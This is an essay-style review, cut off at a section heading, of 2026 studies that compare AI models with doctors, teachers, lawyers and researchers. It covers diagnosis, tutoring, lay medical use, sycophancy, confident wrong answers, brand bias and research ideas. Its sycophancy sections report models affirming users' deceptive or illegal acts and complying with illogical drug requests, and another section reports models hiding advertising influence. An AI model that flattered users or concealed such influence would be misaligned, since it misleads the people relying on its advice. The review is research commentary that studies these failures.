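The most realistic experiment used real patients' records from the emergency department of a Boston hospital. The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified doctors who supervise trainees) each gave a second opinion at three points between the patient's arrival and admission. Two other attending physicians then scored the diagnoses without knowing who had written them. They usually could not tell whether a person or the model had written a diagnosis.

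*Science* published the work in April 2026 with slightly different figures and without "superhuman" in the title. Epocrates reports that the model identified the correct diagnosis, or one very close to it, for 67.1 per cent of 76 patients at arrival, compared with 50.0 and 55.3 per cent for the two physicians. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public (*In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, 2026) that the model "works with the messy real-world data of the emergency department".

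The model's lead was largest on arrival, when the records contained the least information. By the time patients were admitted, the model scored 79.7 per cent in the preprint and the better of the two physicians scored 75.9 per cent. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often have more pressing decisions than naming the disease, such as how urgently to treat a patient and where to send them. Someone else had also already questioned and examined these patients and written down the results.

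### What happens when the model has to question the patient?

Researchers often use actors to test consultations, as medical schools do. Each actor learns a case and reveals certain facts only if the doctor asks. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), junior hospital doctors played the patients in 20 invented cases. They spoke by video to three primary care physicians (the American equivalent of GPs) and to several AI systems, including Google's AI co-clinician.

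The researchers wrote a rubric for each case and scored each item 0, 1 or 2. In a back pain case, for example, the doctor had to ask about fever, chills and injected drugs, since these can point to a serious infection. AI co-clinician matched the physicians at judging how urgently patients needed care, but the physicians did better overall on these rubrics.

Three months later, another Google system outscored the physicians it faced. Nagda, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations*, tested a video version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical adviser. It divides the work between three components that run at the same time:

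1. The Talker speaks to the patient. To reply quickly, it looks at only the last five seconds of video.
2. The Planner keeps a list of possible diagnoses and decides what the Talker still needs to ask.
3. The Perception Agent studies a longer stretch of video and records signs such as a cough, so that the system can use them later.

Fifteen professional actors played the patients in 100 cases. Ten primary care physicians, who averaged 4.5 years' experience after specialist training, handled the same cases. Another 20 physicians then scored the consultations.

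| Part of the consultation | AMIE | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 86% | 78% |
| Observation and physical examination | 74% | 47% |
| Clinical reasoning | 90% | 76% |
| Treatment planning | 79% | 67% |
| Communication | 85% | 68% |
| Overall | 83% | 68% |

AMIE's first diagnosis was correct in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 77 per cent for the physicians. When the researchers counted the top three diagnoses, the figures were 98 and 90 per cent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Consultations lasted about nine minutes with both AMIE and the physicians.

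The biggest difference was in physical examination. AMIE regularly asked patients to perform tests on camera, such as moving a painful joint, while the physicians often relied on questions. Nagda and colleagues suggest that doctors are used to doing these examinations in person, and say that more research is needed on how much the extra tests help. Part of AMIE's lead may therefore come from tests of uncertain value, but it also led in reasoning and treatment planning, where its advantage is harder to dismiss.

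The actors slightly preferred the physicians for building rapport, although the difference was not statistically significant. The physicians had to keep their cameras off, which probably made rapport harder. The cases included only signs that an actor can imitate. In separate automated tests, AMIE scored 24 per cent on tremors, 29 per cent on emotional state, and 3 per cent on nystagmus, an involuntary flickering of the eyes. AMIE might therefore do worse with a patient who has an early neurological disease than it did in these cases.

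The two Google studies used different cases and physicians, so the change from May to August doesn't measure how fast the technology improved.

### Do the results hold for real patients?

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested an earlier, text-based AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. A group of 100 adults described their problem to it in a chat before an urgent appointment, while a physician supervised. The physicians never had to stop a chat for safety reasons. Ninety-eight patients then saw a clinician as usual, and eight weeks later a panel used their medical records to establish the final diagnosis.

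Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's and the clinicians' diagnoses as similar in quality, and found no significant difference in whether the treatment plans were appropriate or safe. But they rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and cost-effective. A medically sound plan can still include a test that the patient doesn't need yet or can't easily get, and a clinician who works every day where the patient is treated is well placed to notice.

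AMIE had only the chat, while the clinicians could examine the patient and read AMIE's transcript, so they may have borrowed from its diagnoses. The clinic also excluded pregnant patients, emergencies and mental health problems, so the study covers an easier range of patients than a clinic normally treats.

AMIE's first suggestion matched the final diagnosis in 56 per cent of these cases, compared with the 91 per cent that the video version later achieved with actors. The scores are not directly comparable, because the two versions used different underlying models and diagnoses are harder to score for real patients. An invented case has a correct diagnosis from the start, but in 52 of the 98 real cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis.

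Larger field studies have added models to ordinary care. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) randomised 179 physicians and their patients, giving some of the patients access to a medical chatbot. It examined how physicians' prescriptions and other practices changed across more than 17,000 visits. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a model that gave feedback to clinicians at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Kenya. In both studies a clinician still saw the patient, so neither can show whether the model would have done better alone.

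### Can a model explain good teaching better than teachers can?

A good teacher may know how to respond to a student's mistake without being able to explain how she chose her response. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model could work out the method from teachers' replies.

The researchers used excerpts from real online maths lessons with children in the first to fifth grades. In each one, a pupil made a mistake and a novice tutor replied. An expert teacher later wrote a better reply. GPT-4o read 320 of these examples and wrote a guide to how the experts responded. The researchers compared it with a three-step guide from an earlier study, based on interviews with four expert tutors about their method.

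GPT-4o then used each guide to reply to mistakes it hadn't seen. For example, one pupil said that 6 × 9 + 2 was 99. Without a guide, GPT-4o worked through the sum and gave the answer, 56. A better reply would be to ask the pupil to work out 6 × 9 first and then add 2, so that he finds the mistake himself.

GPT-4o also scored the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness, care and how human they sounded. On average, replies based on its own guide scored 0.25 points higher than replies based on the experts' guide, and 0.68 points higher than replies the expert teachers wrote themselves.

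People with no experience of teaching maths benefited too. Without guidance, their replies scored 0.84 points below the experts' replies. With the experts' guide the gap was 0.43, and with GPT-4o's guide it almost disappeared. GPT-4o's guide improved on the experts' guide mostly in warmth, since the difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. About 60 per cent of the replies written with GPT-4o's guide opened with encouragement such as "Good try".

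GPT-4o wrote the guide, followed it and scored the results, so the scores could have favoured its own style. The researchers got similar results when they used Grok for scoring and when they repeated the first experiment with newer Claude models. Eight experienced tutors also scored a sample of the replies. Their scores had a correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's, but only 0.54 for usefulness alone.

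These results support a narrower conclusion than the title suggests. GPT-4o described some features of good replies better than four experts had in interviews, but it needed the experts' replies to do so. The study also evaluated single messages and did not measure what the pupils learned. A teacher who sees the same child every week can check whether the child still makes the mistake a month later, and change her approach if so.

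### Is a good legal document the same as good legal advice?

Lawyers are among the professionals in GDPval, a test that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Models do realistic tasks from 44 occupations, and experts compare the finished work with a professional's without knowing which is which. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 did best at launch. In OpenAI's figures, it equalled or beat the professional in just under half of the tasks. Its finished work was therefore close to expert level across the occupations as a whole, but this is weak evidence about law in particular.

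More recent scores mostly compare models with one another. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI systems, runs its own version and uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often each side wins. In its latest results, Claude Opus 5.5 is first with 1,866 points, ahead of Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. Under the standard Elo formula, a nine-point lead means winning about 51 per cent of comparisons. The scale's reference point is another model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, set at 1,600, so the scores don't show whether a model's work is better than a lawyer's.

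Newer models don't always do better on these tasks. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra took 24 steps per task, compared with 45 for Sol, so it may have done less work on each document.

Even if a model beat lawyers on such a test, the test would leave out much of their job, because somebody has already decided what document to produce. Suppose a shop owner asks for a letter threatening to sue a supplier over a late delivery. A model might write an excellent letter, but a good lawyer might first ask whether the owner can find another supplier before Christmas, then read the contract and discover that it allows the delay. The best advice could then be not to send the letter.

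A test of legal advice would have to start with the client's problem and let the lawyer or model ask questions. Graders would need to judge the recommendation as well as the writing, and some of the best answers would not include a drafted document.

### Can a model help people run a business?

Business advice is easier to study than medical or legal advice, because profits are easier to measure than good health or a fair legal settlement. Otis and colleagues studied it in a field experiment with small-business owners in Kenya. They gave some owners an AI mentor built on GPT-4 and available through WhatsApp, and gave others a standard business guide.

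On average, the mentor made no clear difference to business performance, but this average combined opposite effects. Owners whose businesses had been doing well before the experiment did better with the mentor, while those who had been struggling did worse.

This was an outcome trial, a randomised experiment that measures what happened to people who received advice, so it provides evidence that ratings and rubrics can't. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and newer models may give struggling owners better advice. Like the UK trial of personal advice, the experiment had no group with a human adviser. Large companies would be harder to study this way because few face the same choice at the same time.

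### How expert were the human experts?

The evidence that models perform at expert level is strongest in medicine. Models match or exceed typical physicians when they answer written questions or diagnose from records, and AMIE did so in short consultations with actors. Evidence from real patients suggests that models diagnose about as well as clinicians but that clinicians do better on practicality.

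None of these studies compared a model with the leading specialists for a patient's condition. The physicians compared with AMIE on video were primary care doctors fairly early in their careers, and the emergency study used two attending physicians at one hospital. Nagda and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a model's treatment plans for breast cancer were comparable to those of oncology fellows, who are still training in their specialty.

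The designs would also make it hard to identify the best doctor in the group, since ten physicians who split 100 cases equally see only ten each. To test for superhuman advice, researchers would have to recruit recognised specialists and give each many difficult cases in their own field.

| Domain | Human comparator | Measure | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians' questions | Physicians with web access | Rubric score out of 100 | Specialised GPT-5.4 59.0, physicians 43.7 | April 2026 |
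| Emergency diagnosis | Two attending physicians | Blinded rating of diagnoses on arrival | Model 67.1%, physicians 50.0% and 55.3% | April 2026 |
| Video consultations with actors | Ten primary care physicians | Rubrics for each case | AMIE 83%, physicians 68% | August 2026 |
| Real clinic patients | The clinicians who saw them | Blinded ratings | Similar diagnoses; clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective | March 2026 |
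| Replies to maths mistakes | Expert teachers | Scores from GPT-4o, out of 10 | GPT-4o with its own guide 0.68 points higher | 2026 |
| Professional documents, including legal work | Professionals in 44 occupations | Blinded comparison | Best model equal or better in just under half of tasks | 2025 |
| Small-business advice | None; the control group had a written guide | Business performance | No clear average effect; strong firms gained, weak firms lost | GPT-4 era |

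## Why can a model that knows the facts still advise badly?

Besides knowing the facts, an adviser has to learn the person's situation, ask for missing information, weigh the person's aims, say how sure she is, disagree when necessary and make herself understood. Many of the medical tests gave the model a complete written case, so the model could skip most of these steps. When members of the public used models to decide what to do about an illness, much of the models' medical knowledge did not inform those decisions.

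### What happened when the public used models for medical decisions?

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial with 1,298 adults in the UK. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) calls it the largest user study of models helping the public with medical decisions. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the best response to each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

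Participants imagined they were the patient, chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any source they normally would at home. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they knew. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

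| Model | Relevant condition named, model alone | Right action chosen, model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in conversation with a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 48.8% | 67.0% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 55.5% | 73.2% |

People using these models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 per cent of cases. The control group's odds of naming one (the ratio of successes to failures) were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to about 48 per cent. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the correct course of action. Overall, participants did so 43 per cent of the time, compared with an average of 56.3 per cent for the models alone.

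The models named a relevant condition in about 95 per cent of cases when they had the whole scenario, but in only about 69 per cent of conversations with participants. Participants' answers included a relevant condition less often still, by at least another 34 percentage points. The larger drop therefore came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those the user never mentioned any further symptoms. Some users asked narrow questions such as "Could this be related to stress?", which limited how useful the model's reply could be. The models also made mistakes. Two users described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, but one was correctly told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

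Participants also found it hard to pick the right suggestion. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34 per cent were correct. Of the conditions that participants finally listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, so they did only slightly better than if they had picked at random from the models' suggestions.

Doctors have a similar problem. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which physicians with a model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. So a lack of medical knowledge can't fully explain why people fail to use good suggestions.

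The participants were not ill. A frightened patient might read the replies more carefully or describe the symptoms less clearly, so the trial could have overestimated or underestimated the problem.

### Do newer models avoid these failures?

Newer models do better on medical tests than those in the trial, which ran from August to October 2024, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether those gains will help real users. In their trial, exam scores were a poor guide to how well participants did. Fewer than 20 per cent of participants succeeded in some cases, even though some models scored above 80 per cent on exam questions about the same conditions. The researchers also replaced the participants with a second model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far more often than people did, and they did well on different cases.

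Mass General Brigham's *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* describes a study of 21 newer models, which were increasingly accurate with comprehensive information but still did poorly at listing possible diagnoses when information was missing. The researchers tested the models between January and December 2025, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses*. The models' difficulty with missing information matches the first loss in the Oxford-led trial, although this study involved no members of the public.

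The obvious remedy is for the model to ask better questions. AMIE, the Google system that interviews patients, diagnosed real patients about as well as clinicians did, which suggests that a system built to ask for the missing information can get much of it. But AMIE's patients then saw a clinician, so the study can't show whether they would have understood the system's advice and acted on it on their own. Researchers could find out by repeating the Oxford-led trial with a current model designed to ask questions.

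### Why do models agree with people too readily?

An adviser who has the facts and has understood the client may still need to tell her that she is wrong. Preference training can make a model worse at this. Developers often begin by fitting a reward model, a program that predicts which of two replies a rater will prefer. A common formula is

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores that the reward model gives the two replies. Suppose that two replies are equally accurate, and that raters choose the one that agrees with the user 55 per cent of the time. The formula then gives the agreeable reply a score about 0.2 higher. The developer next trains the language model to write replies with high scores, so a slight preference among raters can become a strong habit in the model. Developers usually limit how far this training can move the model, which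 weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

Researchers disagree about how much preference training contributes to sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes early work in which larger models more often repeated the answer a user seemed to prefer, so size may also matter. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) challenges the usual explanation and measures sycophancy at different stages of training. One of its tests asks a factual question and then disputes the model's answer with increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the last of which includes citations. The score is how often the model abandons a correct answer for a wrong one.

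A model can also go along with a request that conflicts with what it knows. Mass General Brigham's *Large language models prioritize helpfulness over accuracy in medical contexts* describes a study in which researchers confirmed that five models could match brand-name drugs to their generic names, then sent each model 50 illogical requests. One request said that Tylenol had new side effects and asked for a note telling people to take acetaminophen instead, although the two are the same drug. The models overwhelmingly complied.

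The researchers then told the models that they could reject illogical requests and asked them to recall the relevant facts before replying. With both instructions, the GPT models rejected 94 per cent of the misleading requests, according to The News International's *AI's flattery could spread false medical claims, study warns*. The models were older, but the result shows that much of the failure came from not using knowledge they already had. Few users would think to add such instructions, so developers would have to build them in.

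### How does sycophancy affect the person seeking advice?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did, even when the users described deception or illegal acts. If humans affirmed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would affirm about 60.

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not. The 2025 preprint reports that people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point higher on being in the right and about half a point lower on willingness to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more likely to want to use it again. The estimates adjust for participants' personality,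 background and attitudes to AI.

The experiment measured intentions straight after a conversation, so it doesn't show how many people later apologised or made up. But it gives a strong reason to be careful with studies that judge advice by ratings, including those where models beat Reddit users. It also shows why developers may be slow to fix the problem, since a less flattering model could lose users.

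More recently, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) also found sycophancy when it tested GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o on 30 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 rated whole conversations from 1 to 9 for agreement and flattery, and the average ratings across the two models indicated sycophancy on both measures.

A model can also give different advice in its consumer app than through its API, the connection that programmers use. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) gave the same 1,000 prompts to ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in both ways. One of its measures is whether a model, given the same dispute from each person's side, tells both that they are in the right. A researcher who tests only the API may misjudge the advice that ordinary users receive.

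Changes to training can increase sycophancy as well as reduce it. *Pander Score* (2026) cites a paper in *Nature* which found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic. Developers who want a warmer model therefore have to check that it still disagrees when it should.

Giving the model a memory of the user has a similar drawback, because the details that help it fit its advice to her can also help it tell her what she would like to hear. Access to users' personal details helped in the UK well-being trial, but *Pander Score* cites a 2025 paper which found that context from earlier interaction often increases sycophancy.

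### What happens when advice is confident and wrong?

Some participants in the Oxford-led trial seem to have relied on the model's tone, and one said that "the AI seemed pretty confident". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) examines what happens when such confidence is misplaced. In five experiments, the researchers asked 3,132 people six questions about small details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and let them decline to answer any question. They chose details that online text seldom mentions, and the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all the questions wrong.

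In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult the model declined only 6 per cent. When no money was at stake, people with AI answered 9.2 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 27.5 per cent for people without it. Some people with AI must therefore have given up correct answers they knew or could have worked out. Confidence averaged 75.9 out of 100 with AI and 29.6 without in the one experiment that measured it.

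In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one. These people relied on the model less and answered more accurately, but they still seldom declined. In the version with a reminder of the payments before every question, people with AI declined 8 per cent of the questions, got 16 per cent right and got about 76 per cent wrong. At those rates they would lose 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for people without AI. In the last experiment the advice appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and the effect was about as large.

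The researchers set out to study wrong advice, so these results don't show how often models mislead people. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were often right on five of the six questions, but all three failed on the hardest. People have good reason to follow a model that is usually right, and they might be more willing to say "I don't know" if they had seen the model make mistakes. The experiments also didn't compare the models with human advisers.

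Rewarding users for accuracy only partly worked. A model could instead say when it doesn't know, so the user would have no false answer to adopt. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test this.

### Do models favour famous options?

Good advice also depends on weighing options the client hasn't heard of. AGI's *I modelli IA tendono a consigliare i farmaci più visibili sul web* (2026) ("AI models tend to recommend the drugs most visible on the web") reports on a *Nature Health* study that tested this with medicines. Daiju Ueda of Osaka Metropolitan University and his colleagues created 177,120 scenarios by combining 123 pairs of diseases and active ingredients with 1,440 patient profiles. They asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Flash, Llama 4 and MedGemma to recommend up to three approved products for each scenario.

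On average, 5.5 approved products contained the right ingredient, but one product received 97.5 per cent of the first-choice recommendations. The models mostly recommended brand-name drugs, products that were prominent in Google searches and products with their own Wikipedia pages. They sometimes recommended drugs no longer on the market.

The figure of 97.5 per cent is a concern because the models did not consistently choose the cheapest suitable product. For the ingredients with complete price data, the researchers estimated that buying drugs in the proportions the models recommended would cost $55.6 million a year more than actual prescribing. This is an increase of 1,019 per cent, which implies a rise from about $5.5 million to about $61 million. The estimate ignores much of what happens between a prescription and a purchase. naTemat's *AI faworyzuje popularne leki. Konsekwencje dla pacjentów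 mogą być poważne* ("AI favours popular drugs. The consequences for patients may be serious") points out that the study found only an association with online visibility, so visibility may not be the cause.

*Incumbent Advantage* (2026) offered a model ten skincare brands that differed only in name, one real and nine invented, and the model recommended the real brand in all 670 trials. A shopper might reasonably do the same, since a known brand has a reputation to lose. For other products, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very little general bias towards popular brands across six models, which often left out large, established brands. For cordless drills and hiking jackets, the models tended to favour expensive brands.

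In the same study, stating the buyer's goals and constraints could bring omitted brands into the recommendations. Asking for generic or low-cost drugs also changed the answers in Ueda's study, although the models still concentrated on a few products. An adviser who asks about a patient's budget before recommending a drug would not have to rely on the patient to mention it.

Brand names may sometimes simply help people understand the advice. In *Curbside Chatbots* (2026), among replies that mentioned the antidepressant sertraline, the brand name Zoloft appeared in 16.5 per cent of those written for clinicians and 35.3 per cent of those for patients, who may recognise it more easily.

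Advertising is a more direct influence. HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) describes experiments in which 12 models chose among four named drugs. They chose the advertised drug 47.6 per cent of the time, up from 35 per cent without advertising, but advertising had no clear effect when the advertised drug was a poor choice. When models picked the advertised drug in open-ended replies, they disclosed the advertisement only 29.9 per cent of the time. These experiments used deliberately placed advertisements. *Synthetic gatekeeping in health chatbots* found two studies of commercial influence or repeated brand choices in consumer health, and neither showed that chatbots systematically steer people for commercial reasons.

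### Do human advisers fail in the same ways?

Every adviser has to deal with missing information, because clients don't know which details matter. Doctors do this by interviewing the patient, and Bean and colleagues argue that medical models will need similar skills. This failure arises in the conversation, but the adviser is the one who can fix it. The model is more clearly at fault when it gives opposite advice to two people with nearly the same symptoms.

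People can be misled by a confident human too. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) made its four advisers express high confidence equally often, because earlier research suggested that people who get no feedback may trust the most confident adviser. A client who won't know for twenty years whether her pension advice was good gets no feedback when she needs it. Human advisers may also steer clients towards products that pay the adviser, as the experiment with index funds found, though the chatbot in that experiment steered people more effectively.

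The available comparisons favour humans most clearly on sycophancy. Besides the difference Cheng and colleagues measured, the model in the lottery experiment affirmed people's plans far more often than the human advisers did. But those advisers were strangers with no reason to please anyone. A financial planner who could lose a client by disagreeing has more reason to flatter, so the gap between models and paid professionals may be smaller.

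## Are models' ideas as new and as good as experts' ideas?

In 2024, experts rated a language model's research ideas as more novel than ideas from other researchers. The model's lead disappeared after researchers spent months turning some of the ideas into finished projects. That evidence covers one model, now two years old, and one narrow kind of research. Short creativity tests cover more models and far more people, but they are a poor measure of whether an idea is worth having.

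### What do creativity tests measure?

Psychologists call the test of naming ten very different words, mentioned earlier, the Divergent Association Task. A scoring program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text, and then compares the words in pairs:

distance = 100 × (1 − cosine of the angle between the two lists)

The cosine is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, so words that appear in similar contexts are close together. The final score is the average distance between words across the 21 pairs formed by the first seven valid words.

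In an invented example with three words, "cat" and "dog" are 20 apart, "cat" and "theorem" are 90 apart, and "dog" and "theorem" are 85 apart. The score is 65. If the participant replaces "dog" with "glacier", which is 85 from "cat" and 90 from "theorem", the score rises to about 88.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared 100,000 people with models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several leading models scored above the average person, but none matched the average of the top half of participants. Because the top half was chosen by scores on this same test, its average is well above the median, at about the 79th percentile if scores follow a bell curve. In the main comparison, GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70 per cent of its lists. When its word choice was made more random, it repeated words less often,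 and its average score exceeded 72 per cent of the human scores.

Newer models did not always do better. GPT-4-turbo scored well below the earlier GPT-4. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity*, which covers models with 14 million to 2.4 trillion parameters, reports that extra size helps less as models get larger.

Words chosen at random can also score highly. In *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026) scored models with a newer way of representing words, and no family of models beat nouns drawn at random from a dictionary database. They proposed a stricter test in which the ten words must differ from one another but still relate to a cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words such as "fragmentation", "coalition" and "inclusion". Smaller models generally scored best on this version, while more advanced ones stayed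 closer to the cue and varied less. Neither version involves using the words to solve a problem.

In another common test, the Alternate Uses Task, people think of unusual uses for an everyday object. *Time-on-task and instructions help humans to keep up with AI* found that chatbots' answers scored higher than people's on average. The chatbots' best answers also scored higher than people's best, but that lead was no longer significant once people had better instructions and more suitable time limits. The best answer matters more for innovation than the average one. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) calls comparisons of people and models on such tests contradictory, probably because the methods differ.

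### How did experts rate a model's research ideas?

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared full research proposals in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Every proposal had to be about prompting, or finding better ways to instruct a language model. Such projects need little computing power, so other researchers could carry them out later.

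The study recruited 49 researchers to write one idea each and 79 to review ideas, with 24 people doing both. Participants had to have published at least one paper at a major AI venue, and most of the writers were PhD students. Writers had ten days and spent an average of 5.5 hours on the task. They each received $300, with a $1,000 bonus for each of the five best ideas.

The model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024. It worked within a program that produced ideas in four steps:

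1. It searched for papers on one of seven topics, such as reducing social bias or improving answers in maths.
2. It generated 4,000 short ideas for the topic, using some of those papers as background. After the program removed near-duplicates, only about 200 remained.
3. It expanded these into full proposals.
4. It compared the proposals in pairs over five rounds, and the ones with the most wins went to the reviewers.

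The reviewers also saw a set of the model's proposals that one of the researchers had picked by hand.

Several precautions kept reviewers from guessing whether a person or the model wrote each proposal. The people and the model worked on the same mix of topics and filled in the same template. A model then rewrote all the proposals in one style, and a researcher checked that the content of each human idea was unchanged. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell the rewritten proposals apart were right half the time, no better than chance.

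Reviewers wrote 298 reviews and scored each idea from 1 to 10.

| | Researchers' ideas | Model's ideas | Model's ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The model's lead in novelty was statistically significant whether each review, each idea or each reviewer counted as one data point. The differences in feasibility and expected effectiveness were not significant. The ideas the model itself selected scored about the same overall as the researchers' ideas.

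The human writers were probably not offering their best work. Of the 49, 37 thought of their idea during the study, and on average they placed it in the top 43 per cent of ideas they had worked on. It was therefore roughly a median idea for them, whereas the model's program chose from about 200 candidates per topic. The result is evidence that the model could produce ideas more novel than a researcher's ordinary ones, but it doesn't show how the model's ideas compare with one a researcher would choose to spend a year on.

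The reviewers also disagreed a great deal. Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two groups and measured how often the groups agreed about which ideas belonged in the top or bottom quarter. They agreed 56.1 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance and 71.9 per cent for reviews of finished papers at a major AI conference. Reviewers' overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73), but hardly at all with their scores for feasibility.

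### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas?

In the follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited other researchers to carry out ideas from the first study. Each participant chose preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without knowing whether a person or the model had written it. Participants had three months, earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus, and had to submit their code and a paper of at least four pages.

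Of the 66 people who started, 43 finished, and all but one of the others left for personal reasons. The finished projects, 19 from human ideas and 24 from the model's, took an average of 103 hours each. Then 58 expert reviewers wrote 181 reviews of the projects, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

| | Researchers' ideas, before | Researchers' ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
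|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

After the ideas were executed, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the researchers' ideas on all four measures. The researchers' ideas then scored higher on every measure, but none of these differences was significant when each project counted once. When each review counted separately, all the differences except novelty were significant. The first analysis is safer because four or five people reviewed each project, and reviews of the same project are not independent. The evidence that the model's lead disappeared is therefore stronger than the evidence that its ideas ended up worse than the researchers' ideas. Both groups had average overall scores of 4 out of 10 or lower.

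The people carrying out the ideas could have distorted this result by improving the human ideas or damaging the model's, so Si and colleagues allowed no substantial changes to the proposed methods. Participants had to list every change they wanted, and the researchers reviewed the lists. Human ideas had an average of 2.9 changes and the model's had 3.1, all to details of the experiments, such as which dataset to use. Reviewers also scored how faithfully each project followed the original idea, and the averages were almost the same (6.5 and 6.4 out of 10).

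The one systematic difference was that the participants replaced the human judges proposed in six of the model's ideas with automatic scoring, to save time and money. One of these ideas was about adapting a model to different cultures. Reviewers of the proposal had been excited by the plan to ask native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project complained that they were missing. When the researchers repeated the analysis without these six ideas, the model's scores still fell significantly more than the experts'.

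Luck in the choice of ideas may explain part of the fall. Among the ideas that people carried out, the model's ideas initially led the experts' by about 1.2 points on expected effectiveness, compared with only about 0.4 in the first study as a whole. The initial scores were noisy, so some of that larger lead would probably have disappeared in any second round of reviews. But chance is unlikely to explain all of the fall, because the model's ideas ended up about 0.7 points behind.

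The reviewers' comments suggest another reason. People who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work, and some made their praise conditional on good results. Reviewers of the finished projects could see whether the method had worked. One of the model's ideas, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than telling a model to be empathetic. Reviewers also noticed missing comparisons with earlier methods and heavy computing requirements, which had been almost entirely overlooked in the proposals.

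An attractive description of an untested idea can mislead a judge, even when the alternative comes from a real project. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) reports a blind comparison of 26 pairs of ideas, each pairing a version that researchers had carried out with an untested rewrite. A judge who read only the text preferred the rewrite in ten pairs. Ratings of proposals are therefore weak evidence of how good the research will be.

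The execution study tested a 2024 model's ideas about prompting, so it can't show how well current models' ideas or ideas for a chemistry laboratory would hold up.

### How many of the ideas were already in the literature?

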